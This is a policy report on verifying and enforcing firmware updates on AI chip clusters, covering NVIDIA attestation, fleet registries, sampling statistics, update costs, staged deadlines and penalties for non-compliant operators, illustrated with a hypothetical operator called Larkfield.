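AMD and Intel CPUs produce signed reports much like the H100's, but a regulator needs a report from the AI chip itself. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's confidential computing as the first commercial version for GPUs, and cite research on similar protection for other kinds of AI chip. Some AI chips from AMD, Google or Amazon may be unable to produce equivalent evidence, so a regulator could require attestation on new models and rely on inspections for the rest.

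Shared formats would make it easier for a regulator to check chips from different manufacturers. The H100 delivers its measurements using an industry standard called SPDM, and NVIDIA's results follow an internet standard, RFC 9711. The contents are less uniform, since 23 of the 31 fields in NVIDIA's result have names that begin with "x-nvidia". A regulator would therefore have to work out the equivalent fields for each manufacturer.

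### Dependence on the chipmaker

NVIDIA controls nearly every part of the check. It burns the keys into the chip, issues the certificates, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the main verifier. It does not support third-party attestation certificates for the security components on its servers (NVIDIA, 2026).

Using another company's verifier may not remove this dependence. Intel's service checks the CPU's report itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and it returns no result at all if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. A regulator could run its own verifier, since NVIDIA planned for local checks at sites with no internet connection. The regulator would still need NVIDIA's root certificate and reference values, and it could miss a recent revocation if its records were out of date.

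A matching fingerprint shows that the chip loaded a file NVIDIA had approved, but not what the file does. Much of the firmware is secret, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed the H100's design from patents, published parts of the driver and their own experiments. They could not be sure which of two processors inside the chip produces the attestation report.

Gu and colleagues also read about 4.2 million locations in the H100's control area from outside the chip, to see what an attacker on the server could reach. With confidential computing switched on, 1,042 of these locations still returned values other than zero or an error. The researchers did not show that these locations were dangerous, but they asked NVIDIA to explain them because there was no public documentation of what they all did.

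How much this matters depends on who is checking. The US government can investigate NVIDIA and punish it for false statements. Other governments have less power over the company and might fear that Washington could order NVIDIA to hide something in the firmware. The problem would be worse if Google used its own keys to attest chips it both designs and runs.

### Independent and open designs

The least disruptive remedy is to let outsiders examine the firmware. Petrie recommends independent auditors and hired attackers, because a chipmaker may care more about keeping costs low and avoiding disruption for its customers than about security. A regulator could go further and have an independent laboratory build each release from NVIDIA's confidential source code. If the fingerprint of the laboratory's build matched NVIDIA's reference value, the regulator would know that the auditors had read the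 code the chips were running.

Petrie and Aarne propose adding a small "guarantee processor" that would monitor the AI chip and sign statements about its use. The processor would sit inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. Its design would be published, and auditors could compare it with scans of randomly selected processors. A device could also contain three of these processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority, so that one dishonest manufacturer could not falsify the result.

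This remains a proposal, and its timetable was optimistic. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they roughly estimated that chips with the processor built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the chipmaker's design work to displace existing chips in the most advanced AI work. Adding the processor to existing servers, for instance by replacing the network adapter, would be quicker, but an attacker could more easily separate the processor from the AI chip.

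### How close attestation is to regulatory use

In April 2026, Ansari rated remote attestation built on existing commercial products as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. A version strong enough to resist a government that possesses the chips got a lower rating, "requires R&D", which is for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Both ratings cover a broader system that combines attestation with renewable chip licenses, so checking a firmware version alone is probably easier.

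Ansari wrote that confidential computing on NVIDIA's chips did not yet support jobs that use several GPUs, and considered this its central limitation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes a system that does support them. It encrypts the links between several GPUs and lets a remote checker verify the Intel CPU's report together with NVIDIA's. Extending this to a job that runs across hundreds of servers would be a much larger task.

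Physical access is harder to guard against. Larkfield's staff can open its servers at any time, and NVIDIA does not claim that the H100 can withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers with physical access have undermined attestation on some processors. Ansari argues that the protection only has to make cheating more expensive than complying for a commercial operator. Even a government laboratory could not realistically alter thousands of chips one at a time, and inspectors might find traces of an attack.

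For a national license that covers companies like Larkfield, existing attestation could therefore be good enough to check AI chip firmware, especially if NVIDIA added the counter to its reports and inspectors sometimes opened the servers. Rival governments that wanted to check each other's clusters under a treaty would need the stronger version that Ansari says still requires research.

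## Checking a whole fleet

Attestation shows which firmware one chip has loaded. Checking a fleet, meaning all the AI chips that one operator or regulator is responsible for, starts with an inventory of the chips that should report. If Larkfield sent a regulator 9,990 perfect reports, the regulator would notice that ten were missing only if it knew to expect 10,000. No government yet requires regular attestation from AI clusters. The closest working example is NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence.

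### Building the inventory

Larkfield's own list would be the easiest to get, but an operator that wanted to hide chips would leave them off, so the regulator needs a second list to compare it with. The chipmaker's sales records are the obvious choice, though they don't show later changes of ownership.

NVIDIA's experience with Megaspeed shows the risk of relying on them. *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (The News International, 2026) reports that NVIDIA stopped supplying the company in June 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NVIDIA chips kept arriving, presumably through other sellers. *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (EconoTimes) puts Megaspeed's purchases since 2023 at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, including more than 136,000 GPUs. At the average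 price these figures imply, $787 million would buy about 23,000 chips, more than twice Larkfield's fleet.

Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A running inventory would have made most of the census work unnecessary.

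A chip registry could help officials check a whole fleet if the buyer and seller both had to report every sale. The seller would list the serial numbers it shipped, the buyer would confirm the ones it received, and officials would follow up on any number that only one of them reported. Two dishonest companies could still agree not to report a sale, which is one reason to inspect data centers as well.

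### From enrollment to disposal

Enrollment links each registry entry to a physical chip. When Larkfield installed a server, the regulator would collect a signed attestation report from each of the server's eight chips. Each chip's signature is unique, so Larkfield could not later pass off one chip as another by swapping labels.

The chips would then report on a schedule. Suppose that all of Larkfield's chips could do this. The regulator's results for one day might look like this:

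| Status | Chips | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Reported and passed | 9,871 | None |
| Reported and failed | 9 | Larkfield investigates |
| Away for repair | 72 | The repair company confirms that it has them |
| Spares in storage | 24 | An inspector counts them at the next visit |
| Sold, but not yet confirmed by the buyer | 16 | Larkfield remains responsible |
| No report and no explanation | 8 | Larkfield has to explain |
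| **Total** | **10,000** | |

The eight unexplained chips are probably in one server that has crashed or lost its network connection. Staff can often fix that within a few days, while a smuggled server never reports again, so the regulator can wait briefly before acting. It could, for example, ask for an explanation after three days and send an inspector after ten.

Repairs can innocently change which chips are in a fleet. A repair company may return a server with a replacement chip, which has a different key and so looks like a new arrival. The company should report both the chip it removed and the one it installed. Otherwise the old chip would be listed as "away for repair" forever, and a smuggler could hide working chips by listing them the same way. A time limit on that status, say 90 days, would force someone to account for them.

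Resale needs a similar handover. If Larkfield remained responsible until the buyer enrolled the chips, it would have a reason to chase slow buyers and avoid suspicious ones.

Disposal is harder to verify, because neither a shredded chip nor a hidden one sends reports. An accredited recycler could take a final signed report from each working chip before destroying it, and read the serial numbers of those too broken to respond. If a chip recorded as destroyed later responded to a check, the regulator could detect the fraud from its signature. But a smuggler would keep the chip off any network the regulator could reach.

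### What Fleet Intelligence does

NVIDIA previewed the service in December 2025 as an optional way for customers to find overheated, idle or failing chips. It became generally available in 2026 and is free to owners, operators and cloud customers. The program on each server can read data but cannot change the server's settings, so it could not install a missing update or shut down a chip. The program's source code is public, so Larkfield's engineers could check what it collects.

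To enroll a server, an administrator installs the program, copies a code from NVIDIA's website and runs a command. The server appears in the online inventory within about five minutes, according to NVIDIA's *Inventory*. By default, the program then updates the inventory every hour and runs attestation every 24 hours, as NVIDIA's *Configuration* explains. Operators can download inventory reports as spreadsheets, and the default storage period is 365 days, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. So an operator willing to cooperate could already give a regulator a year of records.

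Those records would contain little information about Larkfield's firmware, because the service's attestation does not cover the H100. NVIDIA also limits the attestation to machines that are not in confidential-computing mode, so an operator with newer chips would need another way to check any servers it had put in that mode to protect customers' data.

Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* reports that the location feature sends signals to the chips and compares their response times with expected values. PC Guide, citing Reuters, reported that the feature can show which country a chip is in. Such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That could be enough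 to show that a chip had left Malaysia for mainland China, but not that it had moved to another data center in the same city.

The inventory also groups servers into "compute zones", which can be data centers or countries. The operator supplies these labels when it enrolls a server. Because they are not measurements, the operator could label a server in one country as being in another.

The service began as voluntary, but NVIDIA is making it mandatory for some customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring program to become official NVIDIA partners. On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. The requirement would include Larkfield if it were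 based abroad. NVIDIA said the service would let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS.

NVIDIA set this condition for its customers, and no law yet requires the service. Voltgrid News noted that NVIDIA had not said when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused. NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Commercial pressure may increase that number quickly. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company that does business in Malaysia, said that if promising to use the tool helped win approval for sales, "by all means, we're going to do it" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

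### What would have to change for a regulator

A regulator could not rely on the service in its present form, because the operator controls the program. Larkfield could turn off the inventory updates or the attestation by changing one setting for each, and it could mute alerts for its whole fleet. NVIDIA's *Usage* also describes a command that removes a server's login details and stops it from reporting, which is useful for retiring a machine. These features are sensible in a maintenance tool, but a cheating operator could use them too.

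It would be easier to hold the operator responsible for a missing program than to make the program impossible to remove. The regulator would compare the reports with its own registry and treat any unexplained gap as a failed check. Larkfield could still delete the program, but it would then have to explain why a server had stopped reporting.

The regulator would also need to choose the random numbers for attestation and receive the signed evidence itself. Larkfield could easily edit a spreadsheet downloaded from NVIDIA's website before forwarding it. Sending the evidence directly to the regulator would solve this, and the regulator would not have to accept NVIDIA's summary of it.

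Rented servers cause a more practical problem. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the program runs directly on the server or in a container on it. A customer who rents a whole server and installs the operating system could leave the program out. Larkfield could require it in the rental contract, but its license would then depend on the customer complying. It would be better to collect the chip's report through the server's management controller, which Larkfield controls. Chipmakers and server makers would have to support this.

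Compulsory reporting could work without hardware tracking or remote kill switches, as long as the regulator could penalize an operator whose chips stopped reporting. NVIDIA says its GPUs contain neither tracking nor kill switches.

### How many chips to check

The regulator may not need a report from every chip. Suppose that a share *p* of the chips is out of date. One randomly chosen chip will be up to date with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such chips will all be up to date with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The probability of finding at least one outdated chip is therefore:

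1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of the chips are out of date, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The formula does not include the size of the fleet, so 299 checks are enough for 10,000 chips or a million.

The formula assumes that each check has the same chance of finding an outdated chip. In a small fleet this is noticeably wrong, because inspectors do not check the same chip twice. If an operator has 500 chips and 5 are out of date, the inspector will miss all 5 only if they are all among the chips left unchecked. With 225 checks, 275 chips are left, and the probability is:

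(275 × 274 × 273 × 272 × 271) / (500 × 499 × 498 × 497 × 496) ≈ 4.95%

So 95% confidence takes 225 checks. That is fewer than 299, but it is 45% of the fleet, compared with about 3% of Larkfield's.

The same method gives these numbers for Larkfield's 10,000 chips:

| Outdated chips | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

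Sampling can thus reveal with little effort that an operator is neglecting its updates, but it is likely to miss a handful of bad chips. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the license. An operator hiding a large training run would need to falsify reports from many chips, so a modest sample would probably catch it. A thief may need only one vulnerable server, so enforcing a rule against theft requires checking every machine.

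Inspectors also have to sample individual chips rather than whole servers, even though whole servers would be more convenient. Larkfield updates all the chips in a server together, so outdated chips will usually be in the same servers. If 13 of the 1,250 servers were out of date, checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers, 304 chips in total, would find an outdated one only about a third of the time. The inspector would need to sample about 260 servers for 95% confidence. One chip from each would be enough, so checking the rest mostly adds work.

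No sample can reveal anything about chips missing from the list. If Larkfield had 500 unregistered chips in another building, the regulator could test all 10,000 registered ones and learn nothing about the other 500.

### False alarms

Checking every chip every day finds more problems, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose a check wrongly fails an up-to-date chip 0.1% of the time. A regulator that ran 100,000 checks a day would get about 100 false alarms. If 10 chips had the wrong firmware, only about one alert in 11 would be genuine, and officials might start to ignore them all.

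If the errors were random, repeating each failed check would leave only about one false alarm every ten days. But some causes are not random. A chip with the factory-approved memory repair described earlier, for example, could fail every time. The regulator should therefore keep and publish a list of known harmless causes, so that operators do not each have to investigate the same fault.

Sampling reduces the workload, but false alarms still occur. At the same error rate, a sample of 299 up-to-date chips would produce at least one about a quarter of the time. Even a chip correctly flagged as out of date may not be in breach, since it could be within its deadline or have an extension.

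Missing reports need separate treatment because maintenance causes so many of them. If six of Larkfield's servers were down on an ordinary day, 48 chips would send no reports. A sudden rise to 60 servers would be worth a telephone call, as would one server that stopped reporting for an hour every night.

### Continuous reports, random challenges and visits

A regulator could collect evidence in three ways:

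| Method | Best at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous reporting | Chips that disappear, and updates that never happen | Firmware that an operator changes between reports |
| Random remote challenges | Operators that prepare for scheduled checks | Unregistered chips |
| On-site inspection | Unregistered chips, opened servers and false claims about repairs or spares | Changes made after the inspectors leave |

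A daily report at a fixed time is easy to prepare for. Larkfield could run old firmware most of the day and restart into the approved version just before the check, unless rollback protection prevented it. This would waste computing time, but an operator hiding something valuable might accept the loss.

Random challenges make this much riskier. The regulator would pick a chip at an unpredictable moment, send it a random number and expect a signed answer before the server could restart, say within a minute. If Larkfield ran old firmware on all its chips 10% of the time, each challenge would have a 10% chance of catching it. By the formula above, 29 challenges would give 95% confidence. The regulator could spread them over a month at almost no cost.

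The time limit would have to allow for delays that don't involve cheating. A network fault could stop a chip from answering, so the regulator should send a new challenge after one miss and visit the site after a pattern of misses.

Visits are expensive, but inspectors can find things that no remote check can reveal. They can count servers, check whether the power supply matches the declared number of chips, and look in the storeroom for the 24 spares.

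Larkfield could pass the check with an empty server that forwards the random number to a chip in another building. An inspector can rule this out by disconnecting the server from all networks and repeating the check from a laptop plugged into it. If the server still produces a valid report, the chip is almost certainly inside it.

Inspectors also need a right to enter. NVIDIA says it will continue to verify chips at customers' sites after shipment, but its main sanction against a customer that resists is to stop selling to it. Megaspeed's later imports suggest that such a customer may still get chips. NVIDIA's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he had come to recognize that "no company alone can stop smuggling". A cluster license could require operators to admit inspectors or lose the license.

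The cheapest sensible combination would be continuous reports to track the inventory, random challenges to check firmware, and visits both at random and after unexplained gaps. If a license is meant to guard only against outside thieves, the regulator could probably skip most of the surprise checks.

### Clusters with no internet connection

Some operators keep their most valuable models on clusters with no connection to the internet. This is good security, and a license should not force them to connect those clusters just to make reporting easier.

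NVIDIA's monitoring program has an offline mode that saves its data to files. An operator could carry these files out of the building, but ordinary health data in a file is easy to alter. A regulator would need attestation reports that the chips sign in response to random numbers supplied by the regulator.

An inspector could bring those numbers on a new storage device. Larkfield's staff would feed them to the chosen chips, copy the signed reports onto the device and hand it back. The inspector would then verify the reports elsewhere, using current reference values and certificate records from NVIDIA. Verifying them inside the cluster would be harder, because even Intel's local verifier relies on NVIDIA's online service for those values and records. Larkfield could instead type in one random number by hand and have software derive a different one for each chip, to protect the cluster from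 an infected device.

Such visits might happen only every few months. To check the cluster between visits, the regulator could leave a sealed device there that sends challenges at random times and stores the answers until the next visit. The operator should be able to examine the device's design, and keep the device when the regulator has finished with it, because it would have to trust that the device could not leak data. Readings of the chips' rollback counters would also help to cover the time between visits.

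### Keeping customers' work private

To check a firmware version, the regulator needs the chip's identity, its signed fingerprints, the random number and the version. None of these contains a customer's code, and the check does not require access to anyone's model or data.

Fleet Intelligence also collects data on power, memory and how busy each chip is. A month of this data could show when a customer started a large training run and roughly how many chips it used, which a competitor would like to know. Operators can configure the program not to send these measurements. A regulator interested only in patching should not ask for them, and collecting them to monitor training should require a separate justification.

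Larkfield could also keep most of its reports on its own premises. Each day the regulator would publish a random number, and every chip would use it in a signed report. Larkfield would compute one fingerprint of all 10,000 reports and send only that. The regulator would then pick 299 chips at random, about 3% of the total, and Larkfield would hand over their reports with a short mathematical proof that they belonged to the original set. Because it had already sent the fingerprint, Larkfield could not replace a bad report after learning which chips the regulator had chosen.

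How customers use the chips is harder to check without exposing their work. The guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne proposed in 2025 could, for example, confirm that a job stayed below a computing limit without revealing the job's code or data. Nobody has deployed that hardware yet, whereas firmware checks can already keep customers' work private.

The regulator's records would need protection too. A thief who stole a database of every large cluster's location and firmware could see which data centers had not yet fixed a known flaw. The regulator could reduce the danger by storing chip identities separately from operators' names and deleting the details of old checks once the chips had passed newer ones.

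## Installing updates on a working cluster

Attestation can show that a chip has old firmware, but someone still has to install the new version, usually on machines that customers are using. No government regulates how operators do this on AI clusters. Today's procedures come from NVIDIA and the companies that run the clusters.

### One fix, from release to restart

NVIDIA's July 2026 release for its eight-chip B200 server included security updates for the tray that carries the AI chips (*DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*). The newer B300 server received security fixes in May and August (*DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.05.1* and *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*). An operator can therefore expect several such fixes a year. Suppose NVIDIA releases one for Larkfield's H100s.

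Larkfield would first test the update on a few servers that no customer is using. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests firmware for a network card it designed for its ordinary servers. Meta runs short tests every day and tests lasting several days every week, using different combinations of firmware, driver and operating system kernel. A release takes about two weeks to pass. Meta can then try it on a small share of working servers before installing it everywhere. Larkfield might run its own trial on 25 servers for a week.

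Staff then update the rest of the fleet in batches. The job scheduler stops sending work to a batch, and staff either wait for the running jobs to finish or move them elsewhere. All use of the chips then has to stop. NVIDIA warns that even its command for checking a chip's status can block the update, and that a heavy workload during the update can leave a component unusable.

Staff update the management controller first, then the other parts of the server, and then everything on the AI chips' tray at once. They restart the server and compare its firmware versions with the new release. Later they cut the power completely for five or six minutes, update the network adapters and restart again. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for the H100 server puts the update time at about 90 minutes for the server's two trays and 30 for the network adapters.

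The final check has to come after the last restart. A bug NVIDIA lists in the management software for one of its network products can leave new firmware installed but inactive. During one emergency, Meta's monitoring showed only the active version, so engineers could not see which servers had the fix waiting to be activated. Once a batch passes, Larkfield can run a short training job on it and return it to service.

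An operator that has skipped several releases may have to update in stages. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for B200 servers requires installing an intermediate version first if the chip firmware is very old, because a direct update might fail.

### Why a large training job makes this harder

In a large training job, each chip has to wait for results from the others, so Larkfield can't remove a few servers and let the rest take over their work, as it could if it ran a website. When researchers trained a model on 480 GPUs, one failed GPU meant restarting the whole job, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). They kept four spare servers for the 60 in use and restarted from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the job's state.

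Planned maintenance causes only a small part of the disruption. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training on 16,384 H100s. Only 47 were planned, for firmware upgrades and other changes such as new settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A more recent ByteDance job on 9,600 GPUs reached 97% over three months, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

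Meta does most of this maintenance with "maintenance trains" (Meta, 2024). A train takes a small group of servers out of service, installs every update they need, returns them to service and moves on to the next group. Servers in one cluster can briefly have different firmware or drivers, but the software inside each training job is always the same on every server. Meta says smaller operators can often update a whole cluster in one maintenance window, but that this would be too risky and impractical at its own scale.

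Operators can also install updates when a job fails. ByteDance stops a job immediately for an urgent fix to its training software. Less urgent changes wait until the job next fails or a set period, such as 24 hours, has passed, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Firmware takes too long to install during a brief stop, but an operator could keep servers with updated firmware ready to swap in.

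Even Meta can take months to update every machine. Updating its network cards through maintenance trains took about 60 days for 90% of the fleet and more than 120 days for the last servers, partly because a server under repair blocked updates to the others in its enclosure. A tool that updated specific servers cut the rollout to less than four weeks. Larkfield's fleet is far smaller, but to meet a 60-day legal deadline it would also have to keep track of machines under repair.

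### Drivers, firmware and AI software have to match

An update to one layer of software can stop another from working. DigitalOcean's *How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?* describes a server on which Fabric Manager, an NVIDIA program that manages the links between AI chips, was slightly newer than the driver. One fix was to return to an older Fabric Manager. If a regulator's minimum version had ruled this out, the operator would have had to update the driver instead.

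Newer systems have more parts whose versions must match. For racks of NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 chips, operators must follow one "recipe" of firmware and software versions on all devices, according to NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update*. The switches that link the chips have their own six-step update sequence, which NVIDIA estimates takes nearly 40 minutes if a release includes all six steps.

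The supported operating systems also change between firmware releases. The March 2026 release for the B200 supported version 7.4.0 of NVIDIA's operating system, while the July release listed 7.5.0 instead. An operator that wanted the July security fixes might therefore have had to update the operating system as well as the firmware to keep a supported combination.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes similar problems on a Swiss supercomputer, where the team trained a model on up to 4,096 NVIDIA chips. Mismatched versions of two communication programs made the links between chips unstable. A flaw in the Linux kernel also kept crashing servers. Developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest kernel validated for the supercomputer still had it. The team stopped the crashes by adding its own corrected code to NVIDIA's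 driver.

That repair would fail a simple version requirement because the kernel's version number would still be too low, and the altered driver would not match its published fingerprint. A regulator needs a way to approve such repairs, and should also confirm that suppliers support the required combination of versions before the period for installing them begins.

### What an update costs

The cost of an update has two main parts:

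> Cost = (chips out of service × hours × hourly price) + (chips in the interrupted job × hours lost × hourly price × number of interruptions)

The hours lost include restarting the job and repeating any work done since the last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but takes time itself. Coles and colleagues balanced the two with the Young–Daly formula, which sets the best interval between checkpoints at roughly:

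> √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

Suppose Larkfield has one training job on 8,000 chips and uses the other 2,000 for small jobs that are easy to move. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, the failure rate in Meta's log means that the large job would fail about every 6.3 hours, or 380 minutes. If each checkpoint takes five minutes of computing, the formula gives an interval of about 62 minutes between checkpoints. With hourly checkpoints, an unplanned stop would waste half an hour of work on average.

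We also assume that a chip-hour is worth $2, that each server is out of service for three hours, including checks, and that restarting the large job takes 15 minutes. Larkfield updates 25 servers at a time, so it needs 50 batches. It updates servers from the small jobs first, then swaps them into the large job, which it has to interrupt 40 times.

| Method | Chips out of service | Interruptions to the large job | Total |
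|---|---|---|---|
| Batches, without saving before each stop | $60,000 | $480,000 | $540,000 |
| Batches, saving just before each stop | $60,000 | $160,000 | $220,000 |
| Batches, swapped in only when the job fails anyway | $113,000 | No extra cost | $113,000 |
| Full stop of all 10,000 chips for eight hours, after saving | $160,000 | Included | $160,000 |

The full stop lasts eight hours rather than three because staff have to handle 1,250 servers at once and the large job cannot restart until enough of them work. Updating in batches is cheaper only if Larkfield avoids most of the extra interruptions. It can do this by waiting for failures that would interrupt the job anyway, but the update then takes about 12 days, with 200 chips always out of service. Larger batches would also reduce interruptions. With 100 servers in each, the large job would stop only ten times and the total cost would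 be about $100,000, but Larkfield would have to take 100 of the 250 servers away from its smaller customers.

None of these sums is large for Larkfield, whose chips produce about $175 million of computing a year at the same price. Four full stops a year would cost 0.4% of that. A full stop every week would cost almost 5%, so a regulator should let operators combine non-urgent fixes.

A flaw that let operators falsify evidence would cost the most, because the sample clause would keep every affected chip idle until it was fixed. If all 10,000 chips were affected, each idle day would cost $480,000.

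The formula leaves out staff time, customers' missed deadlines and servers that fail to restart. Assuming the update itself is sound, Larkfield would lose about $23,000 more if 12 servers failed and each took five days to repair.

### One faulty update on every cluster

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Customers who had chosen to stay on an older version of CrowdStrike's program received the update anyway, because it was a file of detection data that the company sent to everyone.

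*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes more outages in November 2026, which hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA within a week. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked. Only the NSA's outage clearly supports the argument against rushed patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after urgent fixes for PHP, a programming language that many websites use, but the NSA described the work as "scheduled routine maintenance".

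A legal deadline could make such failures more widespread. Operators now choose their own dates, so the first to install a bad update give the others some warning. If a regulator gave every operator three days to install an update, most H100 clusters in the country would restart with the same new firmware at almost the same time.

Bad firmware can also be harder to undo than bad software. A flaw in network card firmware, which affected about 3% of the cards, stopped some of Meta's servers from starting up over the network. Meta's normal update process relied on starting servers this way, so it could not install the fix. The process also skipped any enclosure with a server under repair, which excluded the machines that needed the update. Recovery took six weeks.

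Operators cannot always go back to the old version after an update. For one network card, NVIDIA does not support going back to firmware older than a certain April release, according to its *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes*. Rollback protection would deliberately build this kind of restriction into AI chips.

### Staged deadlines and a right to delay

A regulator could reduce the danger by spreading out the deadline. No government has adopted the following schedule for AI clusters, but it resembles what careful operators already do:

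| Days after the supplier's release | Servers that must have the update | Larkfield's servers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 25 |
| 10 | 20% | 250 |
| 30 | All | 1,250 |

The main objection is that a published fix helps attackers. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Google reported in November 2026 that attackers use AI to work backward from a patch to the flaw it repairs. The temporary protection in the sample clause would therefore have to cover every server still waiting for an urgent update on day three.

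Meta used a similar approach when a firmware fault in its network card was corrupting data. Engineers first made the fault harmless by taking the affected page of memory out of use. The permanent fix passed its tests five weeks after the incident began and took about six more weeks to reach every server.

Trial groups miss some faults. Suppose new firmware crashes one server in 1,000 each day. Larkfield's 25 trial servers would have only a 16% chance of showing the problem within a week, but the fault would stop the large 1,000-server job about once a day. If 20 operators each tested 25 servers and reported crashes to the regulator, the chance of seeing at least one crash in that week would rise to 97%. The regulator could then warn everyone before the second deadline.

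Other faults appear only in very large jobs or after a long time. Network congestion and timing errors often emerge only at full scale, according to *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026). In the Swiss project, a faulty software library crashed small jobs only occasionally but made the largest ones almost certain to fail at the start.

In March 2026, NVIDIA fixed a firmware fault that had made B200 chips hang after more than 60 days without a restart, according to its *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1*. Google Cloud advises customers to reset their B200s at least every 60 days to prevent such problems. Microsoft's November outage was partly caused by a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. A 30-day schedule could miss both kinds of fault.

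Operators also need a right to stop an update partway. Larkfield could pause an update if it sent the regulator its crash records and kept the remaining servers protected. The pause might last 14 days, with an extension only if the chipmaker or an independent laboratory confirmed the fault. Without that limit, an operator could put off updating indefinitely by inventing problems. If the fault was real, the regulator should suspend the deadline for every operator with the same equipment.

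Rollback protection could follow the same stages. Larkfield would install the new firmware first and raise each chip's counter only after the large job had run on it for, say, two weeks. Until then, it could return to the old version if the new one failed. It could also return to the old version to exploit a flaw that the update fixes. If that flaw lets operators falsify evidence, the regulator would have to shorten the wait or send inspectors.

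## What happens to a cluster that is out of date

In the earlier example, the regulator gave Larkfield until day 80 to update its last 12 servers. Suppose those servers still have the old software on day 81. The regulator's possible responses range from a letter to chips that stop working. Governments already use most of the milder responses in cybersecurity or export law, but none yet applies them under a cluster license.

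| Response | Who acts | How soon it hurts | How the operator can contest it | Existing use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Regulator | Immediately, but only as a warning | Send evidence that the finding is wrong | Cybersecurity law |
| Final deadline | Regulator | Days or weeks | Ask for an extension | FedRAMP's corrective action plans |
| Public listing | Regulator | Weeks, as customers react | Object before publication | FedRAMP tells all federal agencies |
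| Fine | Regulator or court | Months | Go to a tribunal or court | The EU's NIS2 directive |
| Refusal of new chips or support | Export agency or chipmaker | At the next order or repair | Appeal to the agency, or rely on the contract | US export controls, NVIDIA's partner rules |
| Suspension of the cluster license | Regulator | Hours or days | Ask a court to pause the order | None for clusters |
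| Chips stop working | Regulator, by not renewing chip licenses | Days or weeks | Appeal before the chips' allowance runs out | None, proposals only |

### From a notice to a suspension

A notice and a short final deadline would settle most cases, because an operator that has updated 1,238 of its 1,250 servers is probably having trouble repairing the other 12. Publicly listing an operator that ignores the notice and deadline puts more pressure on it, but also tells attackers which data center has an unpatched flaw. The regulator should therefore name Larkfield only after the 12 servers are fixed or isolated.

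Fines work best when they rise with the number of chips and days. A chip rented out at $2 an hour earns $48 a day, so a daily fine above $48 per chip would make it cheaper to switch an outdated chip off than to keep using it. At $60 per chip, Larkfield would pay $5,760 a day for the 96 chips in its 12 outdated servers, or $600,000 a day if its whole fleet were out of date. There is precedent for larger fines in the EU's NIS2 directive, which requires the maximum fine for big companies in the most critical sectors to be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But an operator hiding a training run might be willing to pay even a fine that large.

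Either the government or the chipmaker can refuse to provide new chips or support. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) suggests that owners who don't install new firmware could lose their warranty or BIS's favorable treatment of their future purchases. Tom's Hardware reported that NVIDIA already makes monitoring a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia. A company can contest a chipmaker's decision only through its contract, so a regulator should not leave this penalty to the chipmaker alone.

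Suspending the cluster license is much more severe than suspending individual servers. Stopping the 12 servers would cost Larkfield about $4,600 a day, while stopping all 10,000 chips would cost $480,000 a day and hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. A regulator should therefore suspend individual servers unless the operator has falsified evidence or the flaw endangers the whole cluster. Even then, customers need time to copy their data and move their work, perhaps on a part of the cluster cut off from the internet.

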